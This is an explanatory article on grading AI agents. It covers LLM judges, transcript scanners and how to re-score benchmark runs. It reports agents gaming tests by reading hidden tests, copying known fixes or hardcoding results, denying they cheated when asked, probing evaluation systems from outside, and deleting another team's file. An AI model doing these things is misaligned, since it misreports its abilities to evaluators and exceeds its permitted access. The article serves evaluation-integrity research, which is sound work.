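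The effect of the judge model was less predictable. Dubois and colleagues advise using the most recent and capable models, but when Jang and colleagues regraded the 128 runs with five other judges, the full-size GPT-5.4 did worst, with a kappa of 0.51. It failed 27 runs that people had passed and passed only one that they had failed.

The wording of the question put to a judge can matter more than which model does the judging. *CoworkerBench* (Barres, Mekala and colleagues, 2026) gives an agent a simulated workday in an office job, with other language models playing its colleagues. Each task comes with specific checks, such as not offering an advertiser a new slot before the sales manager agrees. The researchers also asked five models, without these checks, whether the agent had handled the workday well. Four of the five objected to only 22% to 38% of the runs that the benchmark's own judge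 had marked as failures.

For each failed check in a run that a model had approved, the researchers looked at the model's explanation. In 47% of cases the explanation did not mention the lapse, and in 39% it described the act that broke the rule but called it correct. In the advertiser task, all five models approved both runs that contained an unauthorised offer, all three times they read them. The models had been given the transcript but not the standard that people had set for the job.

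With the checks, the benchmark's judge (DeepSeek V4.1 Flash) did much better. On 150 runs, its verdict matched the agreed view of two human reviewers 94.7% of the time. In all eight mismatches, it passed a run that the reviewers failed. When it graded 1,057 runs three times each, it repeated its verdict on 98.1% of them. A judge can therefore be very consistent and still lean towards leniency. The researchers also tested each task's checks before using the task. A reference run had to pass every check, and about seven deliberately wrong runs per task had to fail the checks they were written to fail.

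Judges sometimes report things that are not in the transcript, so Dubois and colleagues recommend making them cite the relevant lines. In the benchmark by Barres and colleagues, a program looks up every quotation the judge gives as evidence. A quotation it can't find counts against the judge but does not change the verdict. This check catches invented quotations but not misreadings of real ones. Mohl and colleagues examined a customer-service run in which the customer asked which order contained a tablet, and the agent gave the order number. GPT-5.4 cited the right message but misread the answer as a leak of hidden information.

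Barres and colleagues also let the judge mark a check as undecidable. A run passes only if it passes every check, and a run with an undecidable check gets no score. This avoids forcing the judge to guess, but the missing scores could bias a comparison if they are more common for one agent than another. They could change the overall average only slightly, because just 53 of 6,000 runs still had no score after reruns.

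### Transcripts too long for one reading

Some runs are too long for a judge to take in at once. *Transect* (Pilditch, Voudouris and colleagues, 2026) presents a tool for these runs, built on Inspect Scout, that puts the whole run on a timeline with one position for each output of the main agent. Programs extract recorded facts, such as token use and messages from the human operator. LLM judges label stretches of activity using categories the evaluator defined beforehand. Every label links to its place in the transcript, so a reviewer can check the original.

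One test used a research project that generated about 13 million tokens, 89% of them from sub-agents doing work the main agent had delegated. Claude Opus 4.7 labelled each of the main agent's 580 outputs five times, with up to three outputs on either side for context. All five labels agreed for about 82% of outputs. Only two outputs received the label for forming hypotheses.

That might mean the agent rarely formed hypotheses, or that the scanner missed hypotheses formed during other work, because each output could have only one main label. Pilditch and colleagues stress that checking whether the labels are right requires comparing them with expert labels, because agreement between repeated passes does not show that they are correct. Their tool can also collect verdicts from several models, which may expose errors that one model makes every time, but not errors that all the models share.

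### Four scanners tested on several benchmarks

Mohl and colleagues ran the broadest test of how well scanners carry over from one benchmark to another. They built four scanners, each to detect a fault that can make a benchmark's scores misleading: access to the answer, broken tools, tasks that an agent can pass by guessing, and unclear answer formats. GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 rated each transcript from 0 (no evidence of a fault) to 3 (a fault that affects whether runs pass). A rating of 2 or more counted as a flag.

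The researchers developed the prompts on one set of transcripts, some with planted faults, and froze them before the test. People then reviewed 742 test transcripts. Because faults were rare, the reviewers aimed to read 25 flagged and 25 unflagged transcripts per benchmark for each scanner. The researchers then weighted the results to match the true proportions of flagged and unflagged transcripts. If reviewers read 25 of 200 unflagged transcripts, for example, each one counts as eight.

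| Fault | Cases confirmed by people | GPT-5.4: recall, precision | Sonnet 4.6: recall, precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Access to the answer | 62 | 70%, 39% | 42%, 62% |
| Unclear answer format | 20 | 25%, 37% | 45%, 31% |
| Passable by guessing | 19 | 93%, 62% | 44%, 69% |
| Broken tools | 10 | 74%, 16% | 17%, 12% |

Neither judge was consistently better, and both were poor at recognising broken tools. The estimates are also rough because there were so few confirmed cases. The 95% interval for GPT-5.4's recall on broken tools runs from 42% to 100%. The human reviewers could see the scanners' output while they labelled the test set, which may have biased their labels towards it. Dubois and colleagues recommend hiding this output from reviewers.

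Many of the scanners' errors came from missing context about how a benchmark was meant to work. CORE-Bench, which asks agents to reproduce published research, deliberately leaves software packages uninstalled. GPT-5.4 often reported this as a broken tool, while Sonnet correctly classed it as part of the task. On CVE-Bench, where the agent's job is to break into websites, the scanners flagged nearly every run for access to hidden information.

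Even so, the scanners led people to faults in five benchmarks. One CORE-Bench task told the agent to run three scripts and report the labels on the resulting plot, but the agent read the labels in the plotting code without running any of the scripts. In SWE-bench Verified, a test of fixing software bugs, an agent found the project's real fix in the version history and copied it, including the comments. The researchers also found that CVE-Bench describes some of its success conditions too vaguely.

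The evidence for the other two was weaker. Human reviewers rated the conflicting instructions in KernelBench, a test of writing code for graphics chips, as only a potential fault. In Terminal-Bench 2.0, which sets command-line tasks, the finding concerned one task, which an agent could pass one time in ten by guessing a digit.

Combining the two judges mostly trades one error for the other. For access to the answer, counting a flag from either judge raised recall to 75%, with a precision of 37%. Averaging their ratings and rounding down raised precision to 64%, but recall fell to 39%. A combination had a higher F1 than the better single judge on only one of the four faults, unclear answer formats (0.40 against 0.37). The better choice again depends on whether the evaluator is more worried about misses or false alarms.

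### How many transcripts can rule out a common fault

Finding no faults is reassuring only if the sample is large enough. Suppose 5% of a benchmark's transcripts contain a fault, and the scanner catches any given fault with probability $s$. Each transcript then has a probability of $0.05s$ of producing a confirmed fault, and the chance of finding none in $n$ transcripts is $(1-0.05s)^n$. To rule out a fault rate of 5% or more with 95% confidence, this chance must be at most 0.05:

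$$(1-0.05s)^n \le 0.05 \quad\Longrightarrow\quad n \ge \frac{\ln(0.05)}{\ln(1-0.05s)}$$

The inequality sign flips because $\ln(1-0.05s)$ is negative. A grader that never misses a fault ($s = 1$) needs 59 transcripts. Mohl and colleagues assume $s = 0.8$ for human graders, which requires 74 transcripts, and cautiously assume $s = 0.5$ for scanners, which requires 119. They round these to about 75 and 120, which are also the figures given by the shortcut $n \approx 60/s$.

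The cautious assumption was sometimes too optimistic. GPT-5.4 had 25% recall on unclear answer formats, and at that rate the evaluator would need 239 transcripts. An evaluator who isn't sure of $s$ should use the low end of its range. For GPT-5.4 on broken tools, the low end is 42%, which requires 142 transcripts.

The formula assumes that a person checks every flag, so that no false alarm counts as a fault. It also assumes that transcripts are independent, which repeated runs of one task are not. If 120 transcripts come from ten runs on each of 12 tasks, and a faulty task shows its fault in every run, the evaluator has examined only 12 independent cases. Even if a perfect grader found no faults, that result would rule out only a share of faulty tasks above about 22%.

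For the same reason, a grader that shows no false passes in validation may still produce some. In *Grading the Grader*, Zheng and Hsu (2026) tested graders on 153 data-analysis tasks with numerical answers. Their LLM-assisted grader passed 70 answers, all of them correct. The "rule of three" puts the upper 95% limit at about $3/n$ when none of $n$ cases has a fault, so up to about 4% of such passes could still be false.

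### Whether the problem has only moved up a level

Kirgis and colleagues defend using models to grade agents, even though similar models may be unreliable as agents and the graders themselves need checking. They argue that looking for one specific behaviour in a fixed text is much easier than acting coherently over thousands of steps. Long transcripts are also expensive to read, and the money could pay for more runs instead, but they point out that the judge reads the full transcript only a few times, while the agent's model has to process its growing record at every step.

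For example, if each of 100 steps adds 1,000 tokens and the agent's model rereads all the earlier text at each step, it processes about 5 million tokens. A judge that reads the transcript once processes 100,000. Storing and reusing earlier text lowers the agent's cost, but judging the transcript once is still likely to cost much less than another run.

The argument about difficulty holds best for concrete questions. In the phone tests by Jang and colleagues, the judge made no errors on 27 criteria about taps and selections, but was wrong on 15% of the criteria about what the agent had reported. The argument is weaker where the judge needs to know what the benchmark's designers intended, as with broken tools, or where it has no clear standard, as with the office tasks graded without their checks.

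Evaluators can check a judge against human labels instead of another judge, but people disagree too. In the study by Barres and colleagues, two reviewers working separately agreed on 90.4% of rulings, slightly less often than a reviewer agreed with the judge (93.1%). Discussion can settle some of these differences, but evaluators cannot use labels that contain errors to show that a judge is nearly perfect.

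The reply about cost also leaves out the human work. Mohl and colleagues estimate that a useful measurement of recall takes about 100 confirmed faults. If one transcript in ten is faulty, someone has to read about 1,000 to find them. Programs can save some of the machine cost. Zheng and Hsu sent an answer to an LLM judge only if a program had failed it, which raised recall from 86% to 97%. They still had a person review all 153 transcripts to measure that recall.

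Validation also has to be repeated when the judge model or the agent changes. For a new judge model, Dubois and colleagues advise testing the whole scanner again, which an evaluator can do with the old labels. A new agent requires new labels. The judge that reached a kappa of 0.77 on Claude Opus 4.6's phone runs reached only 0.60 on GPT-5.4 Mini's and 0.49 on Gemini 3 Flash's, though each of these later checks covered just 32 runs.

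## Correcting scores when the transcript contradicts them

When a transcript shows that a run's score is wrong, the evaluator has to decide what to replace it with. A run may have passed because the agent looked up the answer or exploited the tests, or failed because the task was broken, a tool was missing, the grader made a mistake or the agent declined to try. Correcting only the undeserved passes, or only the undeserved failures, can make the overall results less accurate than correcting neither.

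### Passes that agents did not earn

Kapoor, Stroebl and colleagues (2026), in *Holistic Agent Leaderboard*, used Docent to search 1,634 transcripts from three benchmarks for shortcuts and other faults. On AssistantBench, which sets web research tasks, they found eight cases where the agent located the answer online, in either the benchmark's published dataset or a paper. On two scientific benchmarks, some agents wrote plausible results directly into their code to pass the tests.

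A worse fault affected every run of one agent. Its scaffold, which came with τ-bench, included real test questions among the worked examples in the prompt. The researchers discovered this only after paying for the runs, and they left the scaffold out of their results. Re-scoring individual runs would not have helped, because none of them showed what the agent could do without the leaked questions.

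Attempts to cheat are much more common than these few cases suggest. MIRI's *The State of Reward Hacking in AI* (2026) cites METR's finding that Claude Opus 4.6 tried to cheat in about 80% of its task attempts in an early version of one test. But trying to cheat doesn't always lead to an unearned pass, because the cheating may fail or the agent may go on to solve the task properly. The evaluator should therefore record both whether the agent tried to cheat and whether any pass depended on it.

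UK AISI's *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations* reports that every model it checked in its cybersecurity tests sometimes tried to cheat. Asking an agent whether it cheated is unreliable, because models did not consistently admit what they had done when questioned. They described it as wrong less than half the time, and their visible reasoning often did not mention it.

UK AISI therefore has people review the transcripts behind all its published capability results, and it treats the rates its LLM monitor finds as lower bounds. NIST, the US standards agency, also had people confirm each case of successful cheating it reported, and it warns that its search may have missed others.

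Gabor, Lynch and Rosenfeld (2025), in *EvilGenie*, checked an LLM judge against human review on programming tasks and found it highly effective at detecting unambiguous cheating. Efroni (2026), in *Hack-Verifiable Terminal Bench*, avoids much of the need for judgement by building detectable shortcuts into the tasks, so that a program can identify the runs that use them. This is a good way to measure how often agents cheat, but it cannot show that a run didn't use some other shortcut.

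### Failures that agents did not deserve

In the three benchmarks that Kapoor and colleagues searched, agents met at least one barrier in the environment, such as a crashing browser or an unavailable file, in roughly 40% of failed tasks. The barriers did not necessarily cause all of these failures, because agents sometimes recover from such problems and some would have failed anyway. The researchers checked by hand only a sample of the flagged transcripts, so they could find false alarms but not barriers that the search had missed.

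Conflicting instructions caused other failures. Under AssistantBench's instructions, agents should return a blank answer if they cannot find the information, but under the scaffold's instructions, they should return an answer and mark it as unsuccessful. Some agents explained why they were abstaining, and the grader treated the explanation as a wrong answer.

Grading faults can distort scores just as much. Kirgis and colleagues cite a scoring bug in HCAST, one of the task sets METR uses, that led to a 16% underestimate of Claude Sonnet 4.5's performance. On CORE-Bench, the grader accepted too narrow a range of numerical answers, and Claude Opus 4.5 lost 17%.

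A configuration mistake made one of UK AISI's cybersecurity tasks impossible to solve. In its persistent attempts to get around this, the agent tried to reach the evaluation systems from an outside service and set off a security alert. Because the agent could only have passed by cheating, a failure would not have been evidence about its hacking ability. The transcript is still worth keeping as evidence of how the agent behaves when it is stuck.

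### Refusals counted as inability

Refusals are harder to classify because the agent really did not do the task. *Assuring agent safety evaluations by analysing transcripts*, by Wynne and Ududec at UK AISI, reviews 6,390 transcripts from nine models that each attempted 71 cybersecurity tasks ten times. About 30% of the transcripts from one model, labelled B4, were unusually long, at around 800 messages. In those transcripts, 95% of the model's messages were some version of "I'm sorry, but I can't comply with that". The model usually entered these refusals through the tool for submitting answers, which it called 60,000 times in 710 attempts.

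A newer model from the same developer used a stock refusal phrase in 10% of its transcripts, and 31% contained a usage-policy flag. Three other models tended to give up partway. On ten tasks they failed to solve, 20% to 60% of their messages said the task was unsolvable, asked for more information or told the user what to do.

UK AISI's headline figure was the share of tasks that a model solved at least once in ten attempts, so the effect of refusals depends on how they are spread across tasks. If a model solves a task in 30% of the attempts it doesn't refuse, three refusals in ten attempts lower its chance of at least one success only from 97% to 92%. But if it refuses all ten times, the task scores zero however capable the model is.

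Counting refusals as failures is right for measuring what the released model will do when asked, but wrong for measuring what it could do, which is usually what a safety evaluator wants to know about hacking. Suppose an agent passes 28 of 100 runs, fails 42 and refuses 30. It scores 28% if refusals count as failures and 40% if they are left out. If it could have done every task it refused, its true success rate would be 58%.

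The 40% figure assumes that the refused tasks were about as hard as the rest, but an agent may well refuse the most serious hacking tasks, which may also be the hardest. To narrow the 28–58% range, the evaluator has to rerun the refused tasks with other instructions or a less restricted model. Wynne and Ududec did not do this, so they could say that B4 might have scored much higher, but they could not estimate how much higher.

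### How METR reviews and re-scores runs

METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* describes its routine procedure for correcting scores. METR starts six independent runs on each task, or roughly 1,000 runs. It restarts runs if the test equipment breaks and repairs faulty tasks. LLMs, keyword searches and people then flag runs that may involve cheating. Several human reviewers check the flagged runs and decide any score changes before METR calculates the result. The evaluation usually takes at least one to two weeks.

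METR estimates the main result, the agent's 50% time horizon, by fitting a curve to the agent's results on tasks of different lengths. Re-scoring a few runs on long tasks can therefore change the estimate substantially.

### Three time horizons for GPT-5.6 Sol

In June 2026, METR published an evaluation of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. METR detected cheating at a higher rate than for any other public model it had tested in the same type of scaffold. In some runs, for example, the agent gained access to information about hidden tests or to hidden code containing the expected answer. METR normally marks cheating attempts as failures, but it also calculated the result in two other ways.

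| Treatment of cheating runs | 50% time horizon | 95% confidence interval | Question it answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Count as failures | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours | How long are the tasks that the agent completes within the rules? |
| Remove | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours | How well does the agent do in the runs where it keeps to the rules? |
| Count as successes | Over 270 hours | Not given | How long are the tasks on which the agent gets a passing score by any route? |

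Scoring the same runs differently raises the estimate at least 24-fold. Removing the cheating runs counts them neither for the agent nor against it, but it can still bias the estimate because agents do not cheat at random. In this case, removal left METR with no data for several of the long tasks that were most informative. An invented example, in which an agent has six runs on each of three tasks, illustrates the problem.

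| Task length | Honest passes | Honest failures | Passes by cheating | Cheating as failure | Cheating removed | Cheating as success |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 hour | 5 | 1 | 0 | 83% | 83% | 83% |
| 8 hours | 2 | 1 | 3 | 33% | 67% | 83% |
| 30 hours | 0 | 0 | 6 | 0% | No data | 100% |

With the 30-hour task removed, any claim about tasks longer than 8 hours is extrapolated from shorter ones, which is probably why METR's interval for this rule became so wide. Its upper bound of 11,400 hours is more than five years of full-time work.

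Removing cheating runs can also bias the results on tasks that have other runs left. If the invented agent cheated on the 8-hour task only after trying and failing to solve it honestly, its honest success rate was two in six, and removal doubles that to two in three. If it cheated without first trying the task, counting those runs as failures could badly understate its ability, and two in three might be a better estimate. A transcript can often show which of these happened, so reviewers should note when in the run the cheating began.

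METR did not consider any of its three figures robust, because the result depended too heavily on which runs it identified as cheating and how it scored them. METR also regards measurements above 16 hours as unreliable with its current tasks. The two higher figures exceed that limit, and the interval for the lowest extends to 40 hours. METR adds that the scaffold's prompts and the exact wording of the tasks can affect how often a model cheats.

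METR still judged that the model was not far ahead of others on software and research tasks. Because the independent measurement had failed, METR based this judgement on the long-term trend in AI capabilities and on other benchmark scores that OpenAI had shared. The judgement may be right, but it relies partly on the developer's own numbers, and OpenAI had to approve the report before publication. METR states that this review did not change its conclusions.

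### The same rule affects agents differently

The treatment of cheating matters more for comparisons because agents cheat at different rates. Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, a public record of safety tests launched in December 2026, measures the share of runs in which an agent cheated, averaged over 25 scenarios, for 20 models. Faisal (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals*, reports that the rates range from 0.8% for GPT-6.2 Astra to 62.8% for Gemini 3.8 Flash. Rates also differ widely between models from the same company, such as Gemini 4 Neon at 8.0% and Gemini 4 Hydrogen at 18.6%.

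To show how this could affect a comparison, suppose an agent passes a share $h$ of all its runs honestly, cheats in a share $c$, and gets a passing score whenever it cheats. Its score is then $h$ if the evaluator counts the cheating runs as failures, $h/(1-c)$ if the evaluator removes them, and $h+c$ if the evaluator counts them as successes. The table applies these formulas to two invented agents that each pass 30% of their runs honestly, with one cheating at each of the two extreme rates.

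| Share of runs with cheating | Cheating as failure | Cheating removed | Cheating as success |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8% | 30.0% | 30.2% | 30.8% |
| 62.8% | 30.0% | 80.6% | 92.8% |

The agents score the same under one rule and about 50 or 60 points apart under the others. Real differences would usually be smaller, since many attempts to cheat fail. Gray Swan's rates also cannot be used to adjust another benchmark's scores, because its definition of cheating includes actions that overstep a boundary as well as those that fool a grader. In one example, an agent asked to free up storage deleted a large file that another team was using. The evaluator instead has to count cheating in the runs they are comparing.

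### What happens when an evaluator drops faulty tasks

If the fault lies in the task, the evaluator may drop it for every agent. When Kirgis and colleagues dropped the 25 airline tasks in τ-bench that they had judged faulty, average pass^5 rose from 20.8% to 40.0%. The average on the dropped tasks follows from these figures:

$$\frac{50 \times 20.8\% - 25 \times 40.0\%}{25} = 1.6\%$$

Removing the half of a test on which every agent scores close to zero nearly doubles the average score. The average would have risen just as much if the 25 tasks had been sound but too hard for every agent, so the researchers' claim that the increase reveals hidden ability depends on their manual check of the tasks.

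Many of the listed faults are convincing. In some tasks, the answer key required a cancellation that the airline's policy forbade. In others, the grader rejected correct actions because of a type error, or the tool for upgrading the cabin changed only the price. An agent could not show its ability on such tasks. Other faults are more a matter of judgement, such as whether an instruction about checked bags was unclear.

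The separate audit at Amazon allows a rough test of how much depends on that judgement. Both audits flagged 20 of the tasks, and only Kirgis and colleagues flagged another five. If an evaluator drops the 20 but keeps the disputed five, 30 tasks remain. The 25 sound tasks contribute the equivalent of 10 passes (40% of 25), and the 25 tasks that Kirgis and colleagues flagged contribute 0.4 in total. The average over the remaining 30 is therefore between 10/30 and 10.4/30, or 33% to 35%. That is still well above 20.8%, so the main finding holds, but the size of the rise depends on the five disputed tasks.

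The search could also only raise scores, because the LLM judges had instructions to stop if the benchmark had passed the run. This was a sensible way to find undeserved failures, but it could not find undeserved passes. It probably missed some, given that Cao, Driouich and Thomas found procedural violations in runs that τ-bench had passed.

We also cannot infer from a score of 40% on the sound tasks how the agents would do on repaired versions of the other 25. To find out, the evaluator would have to fix those tasks and rerun the agents.

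### "A win is a win"

Some people object to ever taking a pass away. As Kirgis and colleagues describe the objection, an agent that succeeds by an unforeseen shortcut has still shown a capability, and evaluators shouldn't tell it how to work. The researchers reply that a benchmark is meant to predict how an agent will perform elsewhere, so evaluators need to know whether the agent would still succeed after a small change in the scaffold or the environment.

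The objection holds for unexpected solutions that the instructions allow, but it is much weaker when the shortcut exists only in the test. Copying an answer from a benchmark's dataset shows some skill at searching, but it won't help a user whose question has no published answer. Counting GPT-5.6 Sol's cheating as success, for example, implied that the model could do tasks that take a human expert more than 270 hours, but the other evidence available to METR did not support an ability so far beyond other models.

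Cheating can still reveal a capability that matters for safety. An agent that breaks into the grading system has shown that it can break into a computer system, even if it failed the assigned task. The evaluator should report this as a separate finding, because adding it to the success rate on software tasks would hide it.

### A rule for re-scoring

The evaluator should write down how to treat each kind of contradiction before seeing any agent's results. The following would suit a test of what agents can do within the rules:

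| What the transcript shows | Corrected score |
|---|---|
| The pass depended on a forbidden or unintended shortcut | Failure |
| The agent used an unexpected method that the instructions allowed | Pass |
| The grader rejected a correct result | Pass, after regrading every agent's runs on that task |
| The task was broken or impossible | None: repair the task and rerun every agent, or drop it for all of them |
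| The agent refused | Failure for the model as released, but no verdict on its ability |

The criteria also have to cover an agent that tries to cheat, fails, and then solves the task honestly. METR's standard rule is to mark cheating attempts as failures, which is simple and strict, but an evaluator who only wants to measure ability might let the pass stand. Either rule can be defended, but an evaluator who chooses between them after seeing the results could favour one agent. If reviewers discover an unforeseen shortcut, they can add a criterion, provided they apply it to every agent's runs, including those already reviewed.

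Reviewers should not know which agent produced a transcript, so the evaluator should remove model names and developer-specific messages. This will not always hide the agent's identity. One model in UK AISI's review used idiomatic or emotional language in about 30% of its messages, and an experienced reviewer might recognise it by that style. If two people judge each run separately, their disagreements at least show how often the decision depends on the reviewer.

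Evaluators have to search for errors in the same way among passes and failures. Suppose a grader passes 400 of 1,000 runs, but 30 of the passes are unearned and 30 of the failures are undeserved. The correct total is still 400. An evaluator who looks only for undeserved failures will report 430, and one who looks only for unearned passes will report 370. Each correction is right, but both totals are less accurate than the original. Reviewers should also read a random sample of the passes and failures that a scanner did not flag, since it may be better at finding one kind of error than the other.

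The evaluator should publish the original and corrected scores together, and state how many of each agent's runs had their scores raised and how many had them lowered. Wynne and Ududec recommend routinely reporting the results of such integrity checks. If the conclusion depends on how cheating is counted, the evaluator should also publish the score under each rule, as METR did for GPT-5.6 Sol.

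## Classifying and scoring runs that never finish

Evaluators rarely get a verdict on every run they schedule. Some runs never start, some end before the agent chooses to stop or submit, and some finish but go ungraded because the grader crashes. In *Agents Are Systems, Not Models*, Wiedmann, Girrbach and colleagues (2026) gave agents 5, 10 or 20 minutes for scientific tasks such as predicting how RNA molecules fold. In 19.3% of their 8,640 main runs, the agent used up the time without submitting an answer. How the evaluator scores such runs can determine which of two agents scores higher overall.

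### Finding the cause in the log

The right score depends on why the run ended. *AGIBenchmark* (Zhu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested 15 open-weight models on 24 everyday, office and technical tasks. Its harness applied a fixed rule to the logs to assign each run exactly one reason for ending. Five broad causes cover most cases.

| Cause | What the log shows | Usually attributed to |
|---|---|---|
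| The run reached a limit | A timeout or budget event from the harness, with the agent still working up to that point | Agent |
| The agent crashed its own environment | A command from the agent, such as one that fills the disk, and then a dead process or container | Agent |
| The model provider or sandbox failed | Server errors that persist after retries, or a lost machine, with no agent command that explains it | Equipment |
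| The grader failed | A submission or saved end state, followed by a grader error or an unreadable verdict | Equipment |
| The run never started | A login error, failed software build or setup timeout, and no message from the model | Equipment |

Crashes are easy to misclassify because the log may show only that the container stopped. If other agents' runs on the same machine crashed at the same moment, the equipment is the likely cause. If replaying the agent's last commands crashes a fresh copy of the environment, the agent probably caused the original crash.

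When a grader fails, the agent rarely has to repeat the run if the end state survives. Zhu and colleagues' harness saves the end state before scoring for this reason. Grading again can also show that an apparent agent failure wasn't the agent's fault. In *Accelerate Bench*, Liu, Li and colleagues (2026) asked agents to make scientific programs run faster, and later regraded 173 of the finished programs twice. Three failed to run in one grading but not in the other.

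### Causes that are hard to assign

Running out of memory can be the agent's fault or the task's. Liu and colleagues count it against the agent. The log shows it as exit code 137, which means something outside the process killed it. Running out of memory is the most common cause, but the harness can kill a process in the same way, so the evaluator should check for a matching out-of-memory record.

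Running out of memory should count against the agent only if the memory limit leaves room for a correct solution. In *Benchmarks as Software*, Buchanan, Zhou and colleagues (2026) found that some limits in Terminal-Bench 2.0 were too tight. They repaired 28 of its 89 tasks, eight of which had environment faults, such as memory limits that the reference solution, the grader or an agent reached. In the repaired version, Terminal-Bench 2.1, they raised these limits to at least 1.5 times what the reference solution needed. An evaluator can compare any task's memory limit with what its reference solution needs. A run that exhausts the memory has failed if the reference solution fits with room to spare, but if the reference solution doesn't fit, the task is broken for every agent.

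Buchanan and colleagues describe an earlier audit by the AI company Z.ai that found such faults. In one task, builds ran out of memory until Z.ai limited the number of processor cores visible to the software. A missing software package had also crashed the agent program. According to Z.ai, fixing the environments raised Claude Opus 4.5's score from 52.4% to 57.9%.

A slow model service can push a run past its time limit while the agent waits for a reply. To detect this, the harness needs two time measurements for each request. Zhu and colleagues recorded the total time and the time the model server reported working. The two normally agreed to within a minute. For two requests, the total was more than 3,100 seconds, but the server had worked for only 435 and 811 seconds. The computer had gone to sleep during one request and probably during the other.

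The researchers kept both runs because neither request had reached its limit of 3,710 seconds. If one had, the evaluator could have subtracted the unexplained wait and checked whether the run would still have been within its limit. This adjustment doesn't suit a model that is always slow, since its users will have to wait too.

Some runs end because the software does not recognise the agent's attempt to act. In Zhu and colleagues' test, 64 of the 72 runs by Nemotron 3 Nano, a small Nvidia model, ended because the model sent text with no recognised tool call. In 60 of these runs, the text was a tool call in a format that the model server could not read. The researchers had decided beforehand to attribute such endings to the model, which completed none of the 24 tasks under normal conditions. They say its results mostly reflect this incompatibility. As with refusals, the score of zero reflects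 what a user of this set-up would get rather than what the model can do.

In Liu and colleagues' test, three of Claude Opus 5.5's 32 runs ended when the provider's safety system flagged them as cybersecurity or biology content. The researchers counted these runs as failures. Claude Code, the scaffold in these runs, normally hands flagged requests to another Claude model, but the researchers' set-up sent every request to the model under test. An ordinary Claude Code user might therefore have got a result.

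### Five ways to score an unfinished run

| Treatment | For | Against |
|---|---|---|
| Count it as a failure | Simple, and fair to a user who needed the result by then | Blames the agent for outages and can discard correct work |
| Grade the end state | Credits a task that the agent had completed before the stop | The verdict can depend on the exact moment of the stop |
| Exclude it | Keeps outages out of the score | Biases the score if unfinished runs differ from the others |
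| Rerun it | Replaces a missing result with a real one | Costs money and makes selective reruns possible |
| Report bounds | Requires no guess about the missing result | Gives a range too wide to use if many results are missing |

A run that reaches a limit can realistically be either graded on what it left behind or counted as a failure. Terminal-Bench 2.1 grades timed-out runs, and Buchanan and colleagues report that 11.8% of them pass. TML-Bench is stricter and fails a timed-out run even if a submission exists.

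Grading the end state makes sense where the result is useful without the agent's confirmation. An agent that repairs a program and runs out of time during an extra round of tests has still repaired it. But an agent that runs out of time while rewriting a working program may fail because of a change it would have finished a minute later. Zhu and colleagues require the agent to declare that it has finished by calling a tool that ends the run. An agent that only writes a closing summary fails, even if the end state is correct. The instructions should state which rule applies, because an agent told that unfinished work counts can save a working version early. Both rules are all or nothing, so partial credit requires checkpoints.

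Bounds suit runs that nobody can score. If an agent has $P$ passes in $N$ scheduled runs, and $M$ runs have no verdict, then

$$\frac{P}{N} \le \text{pass rate} \le \frac{P+M}{N}$$

The lower bound treats every missing result as a failure, and the upper bound treats every one as a pass. To bound the difference between two agents' scores, the evaluator compares the lower bound of each with the upper bound of the other. These bounds cover only the uncertainty from missing results, and ordinary variation between runs adds more.

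The three stopped runs of Claude Opus 5.5 show how this works for a score that isn't pass or fail. Liu and colleagues score a task by the share of running time saved, so each run could have earned anything from 0 to almost 1. Counting all three as 0 gives Opus 5.5 an average of 59.4%. At the extreme, counting them as 1 would give about 68.8% and move it from second place to first, ahead of Claude Sonnet 5.5 at 67.4%. For a more realistic estimate, the researchers gave Opus 5.5 the results Sonnet 5.5 got on the same three tasks. This raised its average to 65.2%, still behind Sonnet 5.5.

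Some scores have no minimum. Wiedmann and colleagues scored one task, estimating the redshift of galaxies, by $R^2$, which can fall arbitrarily far below zero when predictions are bad. An evaluator who wants a lower bound for such a task has to choose a minimum score first.

### What evaluations do now

Three recent evaluations score runs that reach a limit but do not count infrastructure failures against the agent.

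| | Run limit reached | Infrastructure failure |
|---|---|---|
| Buchanan and colleagues | Graded on the end state | Removed from the analysis of how runs ended |
| Liu and colleagues | Graded on the end state | No score, and a replacement run fixed in advance |
| Zhu and colleagues | Scored from the end state as an observed result | One rerun, then bounds if there is still no score |

Zhu and colleagues never had to use their bounds, because all 1,080 runs produced a score and none ended in an infrastructure failure. But only 823 runs ended with a submission. Of the rest, 165 ended with a text reply that contained no recognised tool call, 46 reached a limit on output or requests, 35 got stuck repeating themselves, and 11 ended in a tool call that the server could not parse.

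Infrastructure failures were much more common in the Terminal-Bench data. Buchanan and colleagues removed runs with login errors, sandbox crashes and similar faults, roughly 27% of the total, before analysing how the rest ended. More than half of the remaining failed runs had timed out. The share ranged from 18% in Google's Gemini CLI scaffold to 68% in Claude Code, though the two scaffolds ran different models.

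Wiedmann and colleagues give unfinished runs no score and report the completion rate separately. That rate ranged from 61.7% on the RNA task to 95.3% on a set of astronomy questions. They limited elapsed time, and several runs shared a model server, so waiting for the server may have contributed to some timeouts. However, running code took up most of the elapsed time.

### Why leaving out unfinished runs biases a score

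Suppose a share $m$ of an agent's runs has no verdict. The other runs pass at a rate $p$, and the missing ones would have passed at a rate $q$. The pass rate over all runs is then $(1-m)p + mq$, but an evaluator who excludes the missing runs reports $p$. The error is

$$p - \left[(1-m)p + mq\right] = m(p-q)$$

Excluding unfinished runs is harmless only if there are few of them or if they would have done about as well as the others. Timed-out runs usually do worse, because an agent that is struggling tends to take longer. If 30% of an agent's runs timed out and 70% of the others passed, excluding the timed-out runs would give a pass rate of 70%. If the timed-out runs passed 11.8% of the time, as they did on Terminal-Bench, the pass rate over all runs would be about 52.5%.

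The error can also go the other way. An agent that quickly gives up on tasks it can't do, and works for a long time on those it can, will lose many runs that it would have passed.

Excluding failed timeouts favors the agent that times out more. Suppose two agents each pass 50 of 100 runs, and timeouts make up 68% of one agent's failures and 18% of the other's, as in the two Terminal-Bench scaffolds. Excluding those timeouts removes 34 runs from the first agent's total and 9 from the second's, which raises their scores from 50% to 76% and 55%.

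In the study by Wiedmann and colleagues, two results look alike only because unfinished runs are left out. They measured how much of the gap an agent closed between a language model working alone (0) and a specialist scientific program (1). Finished runs averaged 0.854 on the RNA task and 0.844 on a DNA task, but only 61.7% of the RNA runs finished, compared with 89.3% of the DNA runs. Counting each unfinished run as 0 lowers the averages to 0.53 and 0.75.

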